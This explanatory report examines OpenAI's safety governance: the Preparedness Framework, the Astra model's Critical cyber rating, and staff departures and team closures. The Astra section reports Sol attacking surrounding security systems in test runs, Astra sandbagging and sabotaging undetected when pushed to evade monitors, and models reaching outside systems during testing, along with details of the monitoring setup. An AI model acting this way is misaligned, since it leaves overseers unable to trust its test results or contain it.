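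In the safeguards report, staff must address malicious users and misaligned models (those that cause harm on their own initiative) separately. For malicious users, they can argue that the model will refuse, that monitors will catch the misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will get access. For a misaligned model, they can argue that it cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems watch what it does, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability even if it plans to use the model only internally, as long as that use is widespread.

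Employees outside this chain can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. But a former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the strongest power in the framework. Its Safety and Security Committee is better placed to support the board now that Altman, who makes the launch decisions, no longer helps to lead it. Other original members included Mądry, John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, whose own work the committee was supposed to review. The committee's weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Under the 2023 rules, the board automatically received the relevant documents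 and the monthly report. In 2025 OpenAI promised the committee only "visibility into processes" and the right to request more.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, but said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The companion has a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also brings back persuasion, now called harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. OpenAI must present material changes in this document to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

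### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion, whereas the imaginary team of 2023 had six months' warning of the same danger.

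A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met this threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

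Read literally, the 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The company can argue that these controls were the required standard, so work that met them could resume. But in that case it was writing the standard after it had built the model, and in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

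The controls gave some staff a new power to stop work. Monitoring software checks what Astra does and how it reasons whenever it uses tools. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to ask the chief executive first. This power applies to a single piece of work inside the company, not to the launch, but it is stronger than any power the framework gives the people who run the danger tests.

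Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to show that it could contain both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI therefore also based its case for release on filters around the model, checks on risky accounts and restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

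Evidence about Astra's own conduct was mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

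Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade supervision, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI responds in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is reassuring about Astra's inclinations, but a model that can hide its abilities still makes the framework's capability tests less trustworthy. This hardly mattered in cybersecurity, where Astra had already reached the top level, but a low score in biology or self-improvement could be misleading.

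OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its announcements present this as the company's judgement ("we believe") and do not name a person or body that made it. The table compares the framework's rules with what OpenAI announced.

| Decision | Who may take it | What OpenAI announced about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a threshold? | The advisory group, though the chief executive can overrule it | Possibly Critical on 7 August, definitely on 1 September |
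| Must development stop? | Chief executive or designee, on the group's advice | A pause for work that did not meet the new controls |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | The advisory group gives its assessment; the chief executive accepts the remaining risk | Yes, on 1 September |
| Should the company release it? | Chief executive or designee | Yes, on 3 September |
| Should anyone reverse the decision? | The board, after review by its committee | Nothing |

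The procedure may have worked as written, with a recommendation from the advisory group and a briefing for the committee. But an outsider cannot tell whether the group hesitated or whether the chief executive followed its advice.

By then OpenAI had decided that the framework was too narrow. In July 2026 it had disclosed that some of its models had reached another company's systems during testing. Most of the checks in the 2025 version come before deployment, and the company's internal monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document because models were reaching levels that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. On 18 August OpenAI promised a version that would cover training as well as release, but its announcements of Astra two weeks later still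 used the 2025 threshold. In November it published an outline of safeguards that start at the research stage, when models are confined to sealed-off test environments, and continue with alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff use the models.

### Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro

The people in charge of Preparedness changed more often than the rules. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, nine months after it announced the team. OpenAI did not announce the move publicly, but The Information, a technology news site, reported it. Days after the move, a group of US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all".

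Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the team day-to-day. Quiñonero Candela left the role around March 2025. OpenAI again made no announcement, and he revealed the move on LinkedIn about three weeks later. After years in management, he wanted to write code again, and he described himself as an intern on a team working on healthcare. Nothing in his account suggests a dispute over safety. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, which OpenAI published the day after his LinkedIn post.

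The spokesperson did not name a new head. Instead, OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. She had led the group for two months and decided which safeguards a model needed. Obsolete summarised the preparedness work as now "distributed across multiple teams", with some working on capabilities and tests and others on safeguards.

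This fits OpenAI's new framework, which gave no duties to a Preparedness team. The advisory group and "the safety organization leader" would oversee the procedure together. The framework still required tests and reports, but the people who produced them no longer had to belong to one unit or have their own head. OpenAI also removed the duty to forecast future dangers and send the board a monthly report.

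In February 2026 OpenAI nevertheless filled the post of head of preparedness with Dylan Scandinaro, a senior hire from Anthropic, its closest competitor. That same month, OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability. Scandinaro held the post for about five months.

### The dispute of August 2026

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web repeated the story before asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked first.

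According to both accounts, the work continues under separate leaders for each subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. There was also some kind of reorganisation, since CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending it as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI made the same argument for the July merger of safety and research.

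OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement still form a team with their staff. OpenAI's answer establishes that they have a common manager, Saachi Jain, but not that they have a common plan, a budget or anyone below Jain who is responsible for the whole subject, and Jain was also running safety systems. OpenAI is right if "team" means everyone who works on these risks and reports to her, but if it means a separate group with its own head, the evidence favours the Financial Times, at least until OpenAI names a successor to Scandinaro.

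The report is less dramatic given that OpenAI had said in April 2025, sixteen months before the Financial Times presented a similar arrangement as news, that its preparedness work was spread over several teams. Either OpenAI reunited the work under Scandinaro and then divided it, or the team had been loosely organised for some time. The second explanation would account for how both sides could be sincere.

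Even in 2023, when the Preparedness team's position was strongest, it supplied the evidence, and the advisory group and the chief executive judged whether a model had reached a critical level. The Next Web therefore overstated the team's power when it argued that under the old structure "a named team owned that call". Closing the team would not have removed anyone's right to stop Astra.

It could still have weakened the evidence. The tracked risks affect one another. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to break through technical safeguards could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. If a cyber specialist finds that a model can escape its test environment, the specialists in biology and self-improvement need to know that their own results may be unreliable. A head of preparedness would have had the job of making that connection. The advisory group can make it too,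 but its members are leaders from across the company who have other work, and they know a model mainly from the reports they receive. On the other hand, specialists who sit with the engineers get earlier access.

Later evidence settles only part of the dispute. On 1 September OpenAI described "our preparedness evaluation of Astra", which included automated benchmarks and expert assessments, so the tests continued for at least a month after the reported closure. OpenAI did not say who ran them. The Frontier Governance Framework could provide a clearer sign. It still listed a Head of Preparedness in May, and OpenAI has promised to publish any material changes to it within 30 days, with reasons. But the company could decide that removing a job title is not material.

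## AGI readiness, policy research and ethics roles

Under OpenAI's rules, preparedness results must reach the Safety Advisory Group before the company launches a dangerous model, but nobody there has to read a policy paper or take an ethicist's advice. Policy and ethics staff have to persuade the company's leaders, or publish work that persuades others. Miles Brundage tried to do both for more than six years. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding his team, AGI Readiness.

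### What the readiness team did

Brundage joined OpenAI's policy team as a researcher, later ran the company's policy research and ended up as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits the teams he led with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave. The teams also led work on the first several system cards and published research on the social effects of language models, the regulation of frontier AI and the control of computing power.

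System cards have since become a routine part of a launch. An advisory team probably has its most lasting influence by inventing practices like this, which the people in charge of releases then adopt. Adoption also makes the team easier to close, because the practice no longer depends on it.

In his last role at OpenAI, Brundage advised the executives and the board. He distinguished OpenAI's ability to handle increasingly powerful systems from the world's ability to manage them, which included regulating OpenAI. An employee who studies the world's readiness may reach conclusions that his employer is lobbying against. In 2024, as The Obsolete Newsletter points out, OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have been the first major binding AI safety law in the United States. The governor vetoed it a month before Brundage left.

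Brundage also thought that the term AGI misled people by suggesting a single threshold. He used "ready for AGI" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for general benefit. His team was working on a framework of "levels of AI", under which a company could be ready for one level but not the next.

He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. In his view, whether OpenAI and the world would be ready in time depended on regulation, on how hard safety turned out to be and on the company's safety culture, which he thought recent additions to the board had helped.

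Brundage described the gaps he had found at OpenAI to its executives and board but did not list them publicly, so outsiders know his conclusion without the evidence for it. Outsiders also lack the evidence behind most other internal advice, so they can't easily judge these roles or tell whether a team changed a dozen decisions or none.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and could not say which mattered most. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on every subject he cared about. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he felt the limits had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since people tend to dismiss urgent warnings about AI as hype when they come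 from the industry. Finally, he had told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought the company needed to do, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness for AGI from outside the company.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) states that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on Brundage's research. That goes slightly further than Brundage's essay. He attributes the pressure to the attention OpenAI attracts and does not accuse anyone of tightening the rules, though the effect on a researcher with a finished draft may be the same.

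Meyer also suggested a motive Brundage had not mentioned. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years, from methods for testing AI safety and current policy questions to the arrival of AGI alone. OpenAI had hired senior people with political experience, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. They took over some of Brundage's policy work. He then lost his economists to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Meyer guessed that this might have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage had not answered Fortune's questions when the article appeared, so the guess was unconfirmed, but it fits a common pattern in fast-growing companies.

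The Obsolete Newsletter was more suspicious. It quoted a reader who argued that Brundage could hardly have run out of things to tell OpenAI's executives, so he must have concluded that they weren't listening. Its writer added that a dissatisfied safety researcher might have good reason to leave politely, because a public complaint puts pressure on the company but also discourages other careful people from working there. Brundage did urge people to take jobs at OpenAI, and he thanked Altman, among many others, for comments on drafts of the essay. But the theory is almost impossible to test, because a contented employee would have written much the same essay.

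OpenAI told Fortune that Brundage could have an impact "on a wider scale" as an independent researcher. It offered him funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him it would not review his work before publication. The company was therefore willing to support research that it might have held up if he were still an employee, perhaps because an independent researcher's paper does not carry OpenAI's name. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, since the money could compromise his independence or appear to.

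### Where the staff went

The economic research group, which Pamela Mishkin had led within AGI Readiness, moved under Chatterji. OpenAI spread the other staff among existing teams, and Brundage arranged for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building. Much of the work could continue, but OpenAI no longer had a group mainly responsible for assessing whether the company as a whole was ready for AGI.

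Rosie Campbell, a member of the readiness team, later described its closure under oath. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents and whether AI systems might become sentient. She testified on 7 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she told the jury that the team had been particularly concerned about concentration of power, where a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

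Campbell said that OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she found none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work. In her experience, OpenAI had moved from research towards products, which Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also reports from her testimony.

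In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, such as the company obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily need it. OpenAI's charter argues that the company has to build leading systems itself, in which case the money from products pays for the mission. If Campbell is right, OpenAI could have pursued its mission with less computing power and more people doing work like hers.

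Musk's lawyers called Campbell as their witness. According to The Mendocino Voice, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close Superalignment too, but the company had already done so in May. Her testimony about the readiness team agrees with Brundage's essay. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). The jury ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether OpenAI was wise to close the team.

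### From question to publication

Brundage does not explain each step of OpenAI's publication review, but a hypothetical case can show where a lab might stop research. Suppose an economist at the lab wants to know whether businesses that buy its chatbot hire fewer junior staff.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The economist proposes the study and asks for data on how customers use the chatbot | A manager prefers another project or refuses the data | Nothing |
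| Draft | The economist analyses the data and writes a paper | The team closes, or its members move to other work | Nothing |
| Review | Colleagues look for errors, private data, trade secrets and harm to the company's reputation | They withhold approval, or ask for changes until the economist gives up | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| Publication | The lab releases the paper | A long delay makes the findings useless | A paper, perhaps with milder conclusions |
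| Reaction | Executives, journalists and officials respond | Anger from above discourages the next study | Little |

Brundage's paper on levels of AI had not appeared when he left OpenAI. He still hoped to publish it with the company, but the team writing it was breaking up. There is also a real case like the one in the last row. Meyer recalls that Altman had berated Helen Toner for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was then on the board responsible for overseeing Altman, and a junior researcher would have had far less protection than she did.

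Some review is necessary because a paper on hiring might reveal a customer's confidential plans, and an error in a paper from a famous lab can spread widely before anyone corrects it. But the same reviewers can also hold back a paper because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. People noticed that GPT-4.1 had no system card because they expect one with every major model, but nobody outside a lab expects a particular policy paper, so nobody asks about one that is held back.

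Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a lab completes ten sound studies of AI and employment, of which five find that AI creates jobs and five find that it destroys them. If the lab publishes all five encouraging studies and only one of the others, readers will see five encouraging results out of six, although the lab's own evidence is evenly divided. Checking the six papers for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because readers would need to know about the four unpublished studies.

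### The economists' complaint

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what it could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on an investigation by Wired. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in the preceding months.

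Four people close to the matter told Wired that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. The company replied that it had only expanded its work on the subject, according to a summary of Wired's report quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). Both statements can be true, because a research team can study more topics and publish more papers while its managers grow more nervous about bad news. OpenAI could have answered the charge better by citing unwelcome findings it had published in the same period, and its critics could have made a stronger case by naming finished studies it had held back.

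Cunningham's message is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, since he wrote it under his own name to colleagues who knew the facts. But it describes a conflict between two purposes and does not accuse anyone of falsifying a result. It also resembles Brundage's complaint of eleven months earlier, even though the economists had since moved to a new manager. That suggests the problem lay less with one manager than with the company's position, since OpenAI sells the technology whose effects its economists study, and evidence of job losses could lead legislators to restrict it.

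This conflict had already led Brundage to think that policy research belongs outside the labs more often than safety or security work does. He also thought that a lab still needs people inside who will push it towards good policies. Outside researchers have more freedom but usually less data. In the imaginary hiring study, only the lab knows exactly how its customers use the chatbot, so an independent economist would have to rely on surveys or ask the lab for help.

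### The ethics lead

OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar as AI ethics lead in August 2025. She had spent six years at Meta, where she became chief ethicist and built the company's AI ethics programmes, and had held posts at Princeton and other universities. She left OpenAI in July 2026 without a public announcement. Her departure became public in August, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

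A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she worked mainly on ethical approaches to building models, on how people interact with AI and on the debate over machine consciousness. The person also said that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced.

OpenAI's much-repeated statement about who is responsible for ethics comes from this article. A spokesperson thanked Bakalar and said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", and that ethical considerations were deeply embedded in building models, through several teams across research. In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, an essay from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, 波波夫 (2026) writes that OpenAI announced it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer. OpenAI did not say that in the quoted statement, which describes how the company divides the work.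 It was the anonymous source who said that nobody would replace Bakalar.

Bakalar declined to comment, so her reasons are unknown. 波波夫 blames commercial pressure and a lack of support inside the company. Axios quotes an unnamed source who saw that summer's departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but the article is mostly about commercial executives, and it is unclear whether the source had Bakalar in mind.

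### Does ethics need an owner?

There is a serious argument for OpenAI's position. Building a model involves thousands of small choices, such as how warmly it should answer a lonely user or when it should refuse to take sides. One ethicist cannot examine them all, and the people who make them know the details best. Appointing an ethicist may also lead engineers to treat ethics as someone else's job and ask for approval only when the product is nearly finished.

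Bakalar made part of this argument herself while she still held the post. She told an AI conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that people shouldn't "just come to people like me". She also said that no single person should be "the moral centre of an AI developer". Her remarks only partly support OpenAI. She described her job as leading the work and objected to everything being left to her, but she did not suggest that a company could manage without someone in that role.

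The main objection to making ethics everyone's responsibility is that no one is accountable for it. For example, a chatbot might encourage some users to depend on it emotionally after one research team chose the training data, another rewarded friendly answers, and a product team decided to make it remember past conversations. Each choice may have been reasonable, and each team can truthfully say that it considered the ethics of its own part. Unless someone is responsible for checking the combined effect, it may go unnoticed until users are harmed, and no one will have to explain why.

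Some questions also fall outside a research team's usual work. For example, whether a model could be conscious does not affect its test scores or release date. Bakalar had time to think about this question because it was part of her job. The spokesperson also told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently introduced several systems to prevent misbehaviour by models. These systems address a narrower problem, because developers can be wrong to build a model even if it behaves exactly as they intend.

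OpenAI described ethics as part of how its research teams build models, but this also leaves a gap, because many ethical questions come from how the company makes money. Training a model with ethical care would not settle whether to sell advertising beside users' conversations, for example. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that Zoë Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI, resigned over its experiments with advertising in ChatGPT. She was worried about what might happen to the unusually candid record that users had created in their conversations.

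波波夫 argues that spreading responsibility across a company dissolves dedicated oversight, but also that ethics officers have prestige and no real power. These criticisms are in tension, because if the second is true, OpenAI lost little oversight when Bakalar left. Still, an ethicist without power can keep a list of unresolved questions, bring them to executives, notice when nobody has answered them, and be the person a director or regulator asks. These functions are modest, but making everyone responsible for ethics doesn't automatically provide them.

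A company can also combine the two approaches. In a large firm, every manager is responsible for a budget, and a finance chief answers for the accounts as a whole. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly lists officers in charge of managing catastrophic risks, although many other people contribute to that work. OpenAI could leave daily ethical choices to its research teams and name one person to report to the board on whether the teams had made them well. That person would need access to business decisions as well as models, and enough standing to publish or escalate findings the company disliked.

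## Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

On 25 September 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman put Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined as an intern in 2017, in charge of a new team called Mission Alignment. Mira Murati, the CTO, announced the same day that she was leaving. That evening, Altman announced that Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph were also leaving, along with several appointments, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024).

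Altman wanted Achiam to work across the company and "get all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. Achiam would report directly to Altman, as would the leaders of research, product and security. This was probably the most useful part of the job for the head of a team of six or seven people. LatestLY had Altman's message but still misunderstood the job, reporting that Achiam would be chief scientist.

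### What the team did

OpenAI later described Mission Alignment as "a support function". The company did not publish the team's budget, its members' names or a list of its duties, and there is no public example of a product decision that the team changed. Most of the available information comes from Achiam himself.

At an October 2025 event for OpenAI's forum, a community of outside experts, Achiam described meetings with charities in many American cities about how they could use AI (OpenAI, 2025). His team had also talked to large philanthropies about where AI might do the most good. The host mentioned a recent gathering of university faculty and said the team led much of the company's work with forum members. In a talk posted in February 2026, Achiam said he had spent much of his time on international security and on new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss (OpenAI,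 2026). The work on risk could have been valuable to the preparedness staff, but he did not say whether he had shared any of it with them.

Nearly all of this concerns the public. Altman had also asked Achiam to get the company's culture right, and there is far less evidence of what he did about that. The two tasks can conflict, because someone who speaks for the company can't easily tell the same audience that it is failing. The October event was about OpenAI's new corporate structure, which had just made it easier to raise money, and Achiam was there to explain why it served the mission. "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere," he said.

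Achiam had come close to doing so earlier that month. OpenAI had subpoenaed non-profit groups that criticised it, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena to his home. Achiam responded on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. Achiam kept his job, and he and Kwon appeared together at the forum event a few weeks later. His post is the clearest public case of the head of Mission Alignment holding the company to its purpose.

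### A description from another team's job advert

When OpenAI closed the team, some journalists took it for a technical safety group. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and called it the second core safety unit OpenAI had disbanded, after Superalignment.

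The wording almost certainly comes from a job advertisement for a different team. In *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI describes its Alignment team as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That team does technical research, and the person hired would design experiments, build tests of how models behave in unusual situations, and study how alignment changes as models get more computing power and data. An earlier OpenAI advert for a manager on the same team contained the same sentence, and a copy was on a job site by 16 September 2024, nine days before Altman announced Mission Alignment.

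A reader who mistakes Mission Alignment for OpenAI's technical alignment group will conclude that closing it scattered the researchers who work on controlling OpenAI's models. Mission Alignment had no such research programme, and it did not inherit Superalignment's. The comparison with Superalignment has some basis, since Achiam came from safety research and still thought about neglected risks. Data Phoenix is a little more careful and calls them two "mission-focused" teams. But both articles count only two closures and omit AGI Readiness, which OpenAI had closed in between.

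### Did Achiam have a say over launches?

Some Chinese reports went further when Achiam left in July 2026. Yicai, a business news outlet, reported that OpenAI had moved him in February to a nominal post away from product safety, and that he had lost the right to review new products before launch. *OpenAI权力洗牌* cites unnamed Silicon Valley analysts who considered the new title a demotion disguised as a promotion. It adds that Achiam no longer had a veto over the company's business. Neither article cites a document or anyone who had seen him use such a power.

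OpenAI's published rules do not support the claim, since the Preparedness Framework gives mission staff no role in launches. Achiam could have taken part as a member of the Safety Advisory Group, but no report names him as one.

Achiam's own account also suggests that his team could not hold up a launch. At the forum event in October 2025, when he still led Mission Alignment, he described the board's Safety and Security Committee as the final authority on how OpenAI's technology gets into the world. Kwon then explained that the committee belongs to the non-profit, so its directors have a legal duty to decide safety questions according to the mission and don't have to weigh shareholders' interests. Neither man mentioned a role for Achiam's team. They were trying to convince the audience that the mission came first, so they had good reason to mention it if the team could hold up a launch.

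Altman may still have asked for Achiam's opinion. In February 2026, after the supposed demotion, Achiam still described his work as including trying to join the company's debates about its technology and give his "two cents" in favour of the public interest. That is persuasion, not a formal power. The story of a lost veto may have grown out of the naming confusion, since the head of a technical safety team could plausibly have had one. Without better evidence, there is no good reason to think that Achiam ever had formal power over launches.

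### The new job

Achiam became chief futurist on 11 February 2026, the day the news about his team came out. OpenAI called the change part of routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. It told reporters that the team's members would do similar work in other roles but did not specify the roles, so outsiders cannot tell who took over assessing whether OpenAI's conduct fits its mission.

In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam said he would support the mission by studying how the world will change in response to AI. He hoped to notice problems early enough for scientists and policymakers to start work on them, and to spot good developments that deserved help. The only colleague he named was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the American national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. They would publish articles and research and consult experts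 through the forum. In his February talk, Achiam said he hoped to publish a detailed essay about every two weeks, and called the role "novel and experimental".

Achiam divided the effects of AI into social, economic, scientific and security, and was most interested in how they interact. His main example was the World Wide Web, which let people shop online but also download designs for guns and 3D-print them at home. He tried the same kind of reasoning on a recent fall of about 10% in IBM's share price, which came after investors heard that an AI product might be able to write COBOL, an old programming language in which IBM has rare expertise. He guessed that IBM could end up gaining, because customers already trusted it with this work and it could use the new tools too.

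His other main subject was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A model that can think for longer usually does better on hard problems. Achiam used chess to explain what this could mean for governments. A program that looks ten moves ahead will nearly always beat one that looks five ahead. If AI can plan a nation's strategy in a similar way, the country with more computing power will tend to get the better plan, and its rivals will try to catch up. A country that falls far behind may feel threatened, so he wanted research on how to calm the crisis that could follow, similar to strategists' work on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

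The analogy has limits because a chess program has access to the whole board and chess has a fixed definition of winning, while a government often has to guess what its rival wants. Looking further ahead may only produce a longer chain of guesses. The argument also suits OpenAI, which wants governments to back the construction of data centres. That doesn't make it wrong, but people without a stake in the answer should check it. Achiam also took positions that had less to do with the company's sales. He doubted that markets would adjust fast enough to AI by themselves, and he favoured new or larger social safety nets.

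The new office's first paper, which Achiam and Pruet wrote with Anna Makanju and others at OpenAI, dealt with international security. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised it in the newsletter that carried Achiam's announcement. She wrote that experts disagree so much about how fast AI will advance that the uncertainty is itself a danger, because states can easily misjudge one another. She urged governments not to wait until the forecasts agree. Many people already give governments this advice, but few of them can ask the models' developers what is coming next, as a futurist inside a lab can.

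### Testimony and regulation

Achiam explained the job again under oath on 13 May 2026, the last day of evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the journalist Lopatto's live blog, he told the jury that he tried to think about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security. He called the role "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that Achiam was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. His description of the role therefore helped his employer's case. He described his aims, but gave little indication of his authority over others.

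The press was more interested in a 2018 company meeting at which Achiam asked Musk whether a race to build AGI would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thanked Achiam afterwards, and he received a trophy shaped like a golden donkey. At the time, he had been a full-time employee for only a few months and had no mission title.

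Achiam's work on regulation may have had more practical effect than his essays. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, cites foreign reports that he worked closely with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, and other senior people to promote government rules that fit the mission. 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026) describes this as part of a wider effort by OpenAI to bring researchers and policy staff together, so that standards would be ready before the technology was. Researchers such as Boaz Barak and Noam Brown also took part in policy work. Neither article names a bill or a position that Achiam influenced, so it is unclear whether the rules he promoted were meant to protect the public, the company, or both.

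### Departure and succession

In early July 2026 Achiam announced on X that he would leave on the 24th, after almost nine years. He gave no particular reason, but said he had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He said that few people believed in AI's potential when he joined, but now the whole world knew the secret, as he put it, and he could work for the same mission outside a frontier lab. He was optimistic about the future and ended the post with a dedication to safe AGI.

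Yicai connected Achiam's exit with OpenAI's turn towards business customers before its planned stock market listing. Axios lists him among that summer's departures with Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, and adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. These departures are a fair reason to wonder about conditions inside the company, but Achiam did not complain about conditions there in his farewell, and no colleague has publicly contradicted his account.

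OpenAI had not named a new chief futurist when the Chinese reports appeared, and there is no sign that it has since. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a podcast of 4 August, still introduced Achiam as chief futurist. In it he argued that society may already have entered the age of AGI without fully noticing. In February he had expected people to look back within a couple of years and find that they had crossed that threshold.

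Dean Ball now leads OpenAI's work on the subject, though. He started as head of Strategic Futures on 6 July and overlapped with Achiam for less than three weeks. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that his team would cover legislation, the labour market, catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and relations between labs, governments and society. It would also work with technical staff, the Preparedness team and executives to help shape how OpenAI governs itself. OpenAI compares the group to an internal think tank in its job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*.

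| | Mission Alignment | Chief futurist | Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Achiam, September 2024 to February 2026 | Achiam, February to July 2026 | Ball, from July 2026 |
| Reports to | Altman | Not announced | Kwon |
| Staff | Six or seven people | Pruet is the only named colleague | "Small" team |
| Subject | OpenAI's mission and culture; public understanding of AI | How AI will change the world | AI policy and OpenAI's own governance |
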